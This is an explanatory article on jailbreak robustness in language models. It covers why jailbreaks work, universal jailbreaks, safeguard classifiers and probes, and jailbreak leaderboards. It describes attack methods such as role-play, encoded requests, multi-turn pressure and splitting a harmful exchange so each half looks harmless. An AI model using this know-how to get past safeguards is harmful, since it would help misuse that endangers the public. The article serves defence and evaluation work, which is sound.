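# Jailbreak robustness as a safeguard for AI models: what it protects against and where it fails

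## What is jailbreak robustness, and which attackers is it meant to stop?

Jailbreak robustness is an AI model's resistance to prompts meant to get past its safeguards. The term mostly applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers try to stop these models from helping with weapons, hacking and other serious crimes, and a jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets that help anyway. No known model resists every jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how much work a jailbreak takes and how much useful help it yields.

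### Weights, serving and refusals

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Many leading developers keep the weights private. Users send prompts through an app or an API (a connection for other software), and the provider runs the model on its machines and sends back only the answer. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

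After its first round of training, on text ranging from Wikipedia to computer code, a model will explain how to buy illegal firearms online if a user coaxes it. This example comes from *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article published in The Spokesman-Review. The article also describes the usual remedy, refusal training. Developers show the model thousands of requests it should decline and reinforce the refusals, hoping it will also decline forbidden requests it hasn't seen in training. This works only partly. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on new examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a later round can undo the effects of an earlier one.

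Providers of served models also put safeguards outside the model. Safeguard classifiers screen prompts, outputs or the model's internal activity and block anything they classify as harmful. Providers monitor accounts and ban abusers. When they learn of a jailbreak, they can patch the defences for all users at once.

Jailbreak robustness guards against misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A model that breaks into a computer system when nobody asked it to is a different problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, class such behaviour as a malfunction and treat malicious use separately. A good result against jailbreaks therefore isn't evidence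 about what a model does unprompted. Some of the same tools could still help with both problems, since Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, suggest that developers could retrain their classifiers to catch misbehaviour that originates in the model.

### Why jailbreaks work

Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in late 2022. A famous early one, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), had the chatbot play a character with no rules. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an innocent-looking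 instruction. Mismatched generalization arises because a model's initial training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training. The model can then understand a harmful request in a form, such as encoded text, that no refusal example covered. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 harmful prompts that the team had drawn from the developers' red-teaming (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses).

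The team also checked that the attack worked because of the conflict. When they reversed the instructions in one of their prompts so that they no longer discouraged a refusal, the attack failed on every request in the set. They doubted that larger models would fix either fault, because the conflict lies in what developers train for, and a more capable model may understand more kinds of input that safety training misses. They concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

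These two explanations have lasted better than the attacks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as the prominent hypothesis, though it calls the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood". Kumari gives much the same account in *Explained*, a newspaper guide for general readers. Bengio and colleagues note that many current models resist most of the older techniques, but that people keep finding new ones.

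In their 2023 experiments, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the model gave any on-topic answer to the forbidden request. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or detail, though they remarked that many looked informative. This limits how well the results apply to an attacker with a real project, who needs correct answers and usually many of them.

### Why developers fear universal jailbreaks most

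A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic use a strict definition, under which the technique must reliably get past safeguards on the vast majority of questions in the domain and draw out highly detailed, specific answers. Such a technique in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards.

The reasoning starts from uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Someone with no laboratory experience who wants to make a chemical weapon cannot check scientific claims, so they need answers that are right the first time. They also need help with more than a few of the many steps, and general knowledge is not enough because the steps depend on specific details. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would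 probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

A jailbreak that usually works can still be unlikely to get an attacker through a long project. Suppose a project needs 30 correct answers, and a jailbreak gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 0.99 per answer, it rises to 74%. Real answers are not independent, and an attacker can retry after an open refusal. But retrying helps a novice much less when an answer is fluent but wrong, because the novice cannot tell that it failed.

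Evidence from human attackers supports this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. The company estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. The last question alone still took them three hours or more, so their methods did not simply carry over from one question to the next.

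Anthropic has therefore concentrated its defences on universal jailbreaks. When it first deployed these classifiers, in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. In a later statement on access to its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic acknowledged that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

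The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption about time. A novice might extract a complete plan in one sitting and then carry it out alone. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether that would work, and it claims less assurance from its safeguards if it would. The assumption also fits making a pathogen, which is a long process with many stages, better than it fits hacking, where a single answer can be enough if it reveals a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow technique because of one sufficiently dangerous output.

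### Three levels of access

How much protection jailbreak robustness provides depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. For misuse, these reduce to three levels of access.

Most people can only send prompts to the model. The provider runs the model and every safeguard around it, so an attacker with only this access has to get past all of them through the wording of the prompts.

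Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them, but the weights never leave the provider's machines. An attacker can use this service to train the model to refuse less. To guard against this, Anthropic, for example, filters the examples for harmful content and tests whether the resulting model's refusals have degraded.

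An attacker who has the weights can run the model without a provider. The weights may come from a legitimate download or from theft, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. The attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can choose not to run classifiers. Nobody else sees the prompts. A developer who later fixes a fault can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

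| Attacker's access | Refusal training | Safeguard classifiers | Account monitoring and bans | Patching after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the provider's service | Partly: new training can weaken it | Yes, if the provider runs them on the customised model | Yes | Yes |
| Full possession of the weights | Only until the attacker removes it | No | No | No |

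*Safeguards that the attacker still faces at each level of access.*

The top row describes an ordinary account with a provider that uses all four safeguards. Some accounts have exemptions. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, because legitimate biology work would otherwise trigger them. It also exempted a few hundred other users and a separate product for people with US security clearances. An attacker who stole an exempt customer's credentials would face one fewer safeguard, so Anthropic watches for leaked credentials.

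The same risk report lists eight ways in which someone might get sustained help with a weapon from Anthropic's models. Only three involve a universal jailbreak, which the attacker finds online, discovers alone, or buys. Four others are abusing an exempt account, stealing the weights, using a copy that someone else stole, and asking a long series of innocent-looking questions. Anthropic blacked out the remaining one in the public version. It considers a jailbreak that anyone can find with a web search the most likely route, which is a good reason to work on robustness first, although that work gives no protection against someone who has stolen the weights.

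### Attackers by skill, money and patience

Anthropic's draft scale has separate scores for an attacker's expertise in the crime, such as knowing how to break into a network, and expertise in handling language models. A virologist may be unable to jailbreak a model, and a skilled jailbreaker may not know whether the protocol the model produces would work. A published universal jailbreak is so dangerous because it removes the need for skill with language models and supplies some of the expertise in the crime.

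Attackers with more money can keep trying for longer, but breaking weak safeguards takes little money. The Spokesman-Review reported that in 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful responses from six models. A universal jailbreak of a model protected by strong classifiers is worth much more. By February 2026 Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 to anyone who reported a new one, and it was watching black markets for signs that criminals would pay more.

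An attacker's patience matters because providers repair their defences. In 2025 Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak, so a borrowed technique could stop working partway through a project of several months. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that fixing the jailbreaks found by bounty hunters and external red-teamers had taken longer than it hoped. Providers also have to learn about a jailbreak before they can fix it, and some people who discover one keep it secret so that it continues to work.

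The weakest attacker is the casual user, who types a harmful request out of curiosity or spite and gives up when the model declines. Refusal training alone stops most of these attempts. Stronger defences are mainly meant to stop determined novices. Anthropic set its threshold for using these defences at models that could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training obtain or use weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic says that almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks before it added classifiers, and that it aimed to end this.

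Anthropic makes more modest claims about attackers who are more capable than novices. It describes its standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, which would include an organised criminal group, but its February 2026 risk report limits its case to individuals and relatively small teams. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, under which even well-funded teams with expert members, who might try to develop a weapon nobody has made before, would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It had not yet extended its own classifiers to all the uses such a team might make of a model. It relied instead on the judgement that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not help such a team enough to matter.

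States are the most capable attackers, and they do use served models. The Spokesman-Review reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic discovered them by monitoring activity on its service. A state might also steal a model's weights. Anthropic claims that its weights would be difficult to steal, but it excludes state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders from that claim. Any attacker who finds a served model too well defended can turn to an open-weight one. Against that attacker, robustness protects only the abilities that open-weight models still lack, and Bengio and colleagues say these models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

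## How do providers defend a model they serve?

Providers run several safeguards at once because each one misses some attacks. A vaccine researcher might ask a chatbot why their attempts to grow a respiratory virus keep failing, and so might someone trying to make a weapon. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help that OpenAI's safeguards restrict.

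### One request, layer by layer

The first safeguard is refusal training, which the developer does before release. It makes the model likely to decline harmful requests, but an unusually worded one may still get an answer. The provider can therefore also run an input classifier, which scores the prompt before the model starts to reply and can stop the exchange there.

If the request gets past both, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes activations, intermediate numbers that represent the text so far. A probe, a very small classifier, can check the activations for patterns associated with harmful content. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

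Some misuse only shows up across many conversations, for instance when someone asks fifty questions that each look like homework. Providers run automated reviews of an account's activity to find such patterns, and may restrict or ban the account. They also withhold the most sensitive help from ordinary accounts and offer it to vetted users. The vaccine researcher could apply for this access, and would have to show who they are and what the work is for.

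Some layers of defence stop far more of a determined attacker's attempts than others. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave substantial harmful help on about 16% of them. That figure is low, probably because red-teamers often changed a question's meaning to disguise it. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

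An extra safeguard helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% get past both. If they miss the same 10%, the second adds nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls its classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and block. The chemical weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published in 2025 allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

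Developers then use language models to turn the rules into training data. A model without refusal training writes requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap some in known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn to recognise the same content when it is disguised. They also have a model invent new attacks. Outside contractors supply harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

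The classifiers are language models that the developers fine-tune on this data. The input classifier classifies the whole prompt. The output classifier has a harder task, because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. At every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. During training, the developers compare the estimate at each token with the correct label for the whole answer, which teaches the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. Later in training, they shift towards grading it on its highest estimate so far, because in real use a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

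A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. The team's first prototype prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product. For the next version, the team added many more permitted topics to the constitution, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more.

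The method's main attraction is that a provider can change what the classifiers block without retraining the model they protect. To do so, developers edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

### The January 2026 version

The 2025 design used one classifier to judge the prompt and another to judge the answer, so an attacker could look for exchanges in which each half seemed harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. A coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code. The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

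To reduce compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage can flag exchanges liberally, because its false alarms use some compute but don't lead to a refusal. Suppose that running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The smaller one is about a third of the size, so it takes about 0.33, and sending a tenth of traffic to the second stage adds 0.10. The total is 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which is the share the team reported. Any further saving had to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

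Probes add little computation because they use activations that the protected model computes anyway. A probe only has to multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. The team estimated that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google. Running even a small separate language model as a classifier would take about 8 billion.

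A probe this simple needs careful training. A single odd token can make its score spike, so the developers average the scores over 16 tokens. The training labels also apply to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges start innocently, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the innocent opening as harmless. The developers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it can give low scores until something harmful appears.

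On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The recorded attempts can't show whether this is true, because no attacker could adapt them to the probe.

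In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, to decide whether to block the exchange. The team ran the system alongside live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe had sent to the classifier.

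| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

*Cost and refusals of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared.*

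Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, and it advertises an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that baseline is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probes' clearest benefit is lower compute use. They also didn't weaken the system, which held up best of the four under red-teaming.

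Anthropic still uses this approach. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a probe reads the model's activations on every request and passes on what it flags, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### OpenAI's design for GPT-5.6

OpenAI protects all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable) with a two-stage system for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about one of these subjects. If it is, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk responses.

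Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm or of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's checks for a topic, such as biology. Recognising biology is easier than recognising an attack, so a topic filter should be harder to evade. But it also sends a biology student's homework to the second stage, which takes more compute.

Sol and Terra have an additional safeguard for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's activations while it generates an answer, and if they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the answer resumes or stops. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each one.

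OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples, many of them borderline. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The other layers would have to catch the roughly one in five cybersecurity cases it missed, and the UK AI Security Institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

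The other layers act on accounts. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI can review it more closely, with software and sometimes by hand. It can then further restrict what the account may ask, invite the user to apply for special access, or suspend or ban the user. Many people reach GPT-5.6 through another company's app, and banning the app would cut off all of its users. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that it can act against a single user.

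Two programmes, one for biology research and one for cybersecurity, give vetted users help that the safeguards otherwise block. These users are still monitored, and the highest-risk requests remain forbidden. Individuals in the cybersecurity programme must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, which reduces the chance that someone steals an account with extra permissions.

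OpenAI's reliance on accounts fits its view that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at each turn will have to work harder and harder for worse results. Repeated attempts also give the reviewers more to find. This argument is weaker where a single answer can do most of the damage.

### The price of strictness

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers for biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models. When the biology or cybersecurity classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead.

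Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk "dual-use" work, which both security professionals and criminals do, until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. An example is developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The classifiers should often allow low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and should not block harmless work, such as debugging.

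In practice the classifiers block a large share of the low-risk group and some of the harmless one. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block requests that are probably fine, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will pass because it looks slightly safer than it is. It also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve, because an attacker who gets just past the boundary only gets help with requests in the margin, such as routine defensive work, which are still some way from anything dangerous.

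Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and largest of all in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Independent tests give an idea of how much the safeguards interfere with legitimate use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The safeguards must have blocked more than a third of these exam questions, which have no connection to weapons. Users who get an answer from the fallback model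 are affected less than the lower score suggests, though they don't get the model they chose.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, defends the policy. It argues that if Anthropic couldn't release the model safely without these classifiers, the alternative to getting the older model 5% of the time is getting it 100% of the time. This is persuasive for users who rarely ask about restricted subjects, but less so for biologists, who at launch were already getting the older model close to 100% of the time.

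Users object more strongly when they can't tell that a safeguard has acted. Anthropic at first kept its restrictions on AI development work invisible. After complaints from AI researchers, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restrictions visible.

Most of the requests that a strict classifier blocks are harmless, and this would be true even of a much better classifier, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. For example, suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 84% of the blocked requests are harmless. For even half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to wrongly block less than 0.01% of harmless requests.

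Now suppose the provider adds a wide safety margin. The classifier then catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the others, or about 50,000. It stops four more harmful requests than before but also blocks some 49,500 more harmless ones, which is over 12,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. That could be a sensible trade if the four requests were steps towards a biological weapon, but a very poor one if they were for crude malware that anyone can download.

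By the same arithmetic, providers shouldn't ban an account after a single alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who sends 100 requests a month has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance of two or more is only about 0.1% if the alarms are independent, but they aren't for a toxicologist, whose ordinary work resembles misuse every day. Repeated alarms separate attackers from most of the public, but specialists need another way to show that their work is legitimate, such as the vetted access programmes.

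Better classifiers can disrupt fewer harmless requests without giving up as much protection. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with expert advice, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development.

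Refusal training also involves this trade-off. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But its rate of safe responses to the most severe prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. These scores are for the model without the classifiers, which may catch some of the additional unsafe responses.

### Inside the weights or on the provider's servers

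The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body for leading AI developers, groups safeguards by how they work. Two of the groups change the model itself. One tries to keep dangerous knowledge out, for example by filtering the training data, and the other trains the model's behaviour, including refusals. The groups for detecting misuse and controlling access operate around the model. Only the safeguards built into the model go wherever its weights go.

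| Safeguard | Location | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Inside the weights | What the model learns |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | How the model responds |
| Input, output and exchange classifiers | Provider's servers | Prompts and answers |
| Activation probes | Provider's servers | The model's activations as it runs |
| Review across conversations | Provider's servers | An account's history |
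| Restrictions and bans | Provider's servers | The account |
| Vetted access | Provider's servers | Who may ask for sensitive help |

*Where each safeguard operates.*

An activation probe is separate from the model, although it reads the model's internal numbers. It has its own learned weights, and the provider has to run it and act on its score. The model works just as well without it. Because a probe is trained for a particular model, a provider that changes the model may have to retrain the probe.

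A provider can apply the safeguards on its servers differently to different customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model, but Anthropic's classifiers block Fable 5's users from some of its abilities. A copy of the model's weights without those classifiers would have the blocked abilities.

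## How is jailbreak robustness measured?

Researchers measure jailbreak robustness by attacking a model, and they usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets real help. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests inside a jailbreak and gets real help with 30, the rate is 15%. A tester could get a very different rate from the same model by choosing other requests, allowing more attempts, or changing who judges the answers or what counts as help.

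### Requests and graders

The choice of requests can change the measured result even when no jailbreak is used. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety group, published a leaderboard that compares the safeguards of leading models. As a baseline, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put 360 harmful requests to each model without any jailbreak. They made each request ten times and counted it as answered if any reply gave real help. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 requests that asked for technical details without stating a purpose, but none of the 180 whose harmful purpose was obvious.

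Measuring robustness also requires judging the model's answers. Early tests searched them for words such as "sorry", which fails when a model apologises and then answers anyway. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used a more exacting method. For each of 500 harmful prompts, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain, and a panel of language models then used these questions to judge each answer.

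Each prompt in this set also has a harmless version, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14 out of 100 and scored 22 for refusing the harmless versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for refusing the harmless versions. The experts developed the prompts by attacking existing models, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. To limit this, they spread their work roughly evenly across models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers.

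Automated graders are language models or classifiers, so an unusual answer can fool them. Attack software that aims for a high grade may also learn to elicit answers that score well but give no real help. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked every successful attack by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of answers, so large tests need another way to find out how often the grader is wrong.

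### The number of attempts

The measured success rate of a jailbreak often depends more on the number of attempts than on anything else. Suppose a model gives real help on 2% of attempts, at random, whatever the request. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. Another model might always help with 2% of requests and never with the rest, so its success rate would stay at 2% however many times testers repeated each request. Both models score 2% on a single attempt, so testers can only tell them apart by repeating requests.

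A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a Gray Swan tracker that reports how often a model fails within 15 attacks. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. If the attacks were independent, the rate for a single attack would be about 0.16%. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

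An attacker can also make repeated attempts within one conversation, adjusting each message based on the last reply. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 closed models, compared single-message attacks with such conversations. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4.

According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), all three of Amazon's Nova models held up better in conversations than against single messages. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest attack success rate in conversations of all 15 models, at about 8%. Simply adding more tries to the single-message test could only have raised the success rates, so the two tests must differ in more than length. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Nova 2 Lite against single messages but worse in conversations,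 so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which test they used.

Results also depend on the model's settings, so testers need to report them. In Cisco's test, jailbreak conversations succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, so that the model worked through the request before answering, the rate fell by about 45 percentage points, to roughly half.

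Skilled attackers with enough time may break every model they try. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies reported a 100% success rate across leading models, even though better safeguards had made the attacks much harder. When every model eventually fails, the success rate can't distinguish strong defences from weak ones, so testers have to measure how much work it takes to break each model.

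### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four deployed models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5). They tested five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies, which can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 add something to the prompt, change the form of the text, or supply a scripted follow-up message. The building blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, too many to run. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly across the 23 core strategies, and had an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

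The team then tested each combination in up to three rounds, scoring each model and domain separately. The first round used eight requests per domain, and a combination advanced if it succeeded on at least four. The second used 24 new requests, and a combination again had to succeed on at least half. The third used the full set of 72, and the team called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

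The opening round alone took 240,000 runs (1,500 combinations, 40 requests and four models). Testing every combination on the full set would have taken more than two million. The screening discards few effective attacks, because a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing on more than four of the first eight.

FAR.AI uses "universal" more loosely than Anthropic does. A jailbreak that only just meets FAR.AI's threshold would still fail on up to a quarter of an attacker's requests.

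| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spend per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

*Results that Timm and colleagues reported for July 2026. A jailbreak counts if it is universal in at least one domain.*

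Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Grok and Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for the share of random combinations that work is about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer had mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses, since expert and random attacks did best in the same domains. Many of the successful combinations may be near-duplicates. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, adds the two counts for Grok together and calls them 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks, but the cost model in the technical report corrects for near-duplicates.

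A newer model isn't always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already stop with publicly described defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and passing is less conclusive than failing because the standard omits whole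 classes of attack.

### How reliable was the grader?

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, scored every answer. The first rated how fully the answer complied, the second whether it addressed the request, and the third how many of the harmful details on a prepared list it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a successful jailbreak. The graders did not check whether the details were correct, so the leaderboard measures whether safeguards failed rather than how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

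To validate the graders, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. A second person independently labelled a fifth of them, and the two sets of labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). The automated verdict matched the human one in 89% of cases. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the true successes. Agreement was 86% before the team rechecked the 84 answers where the two had disagreed. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to overstate the grader's accuracy, because any mistake that both made goes uncorrected.

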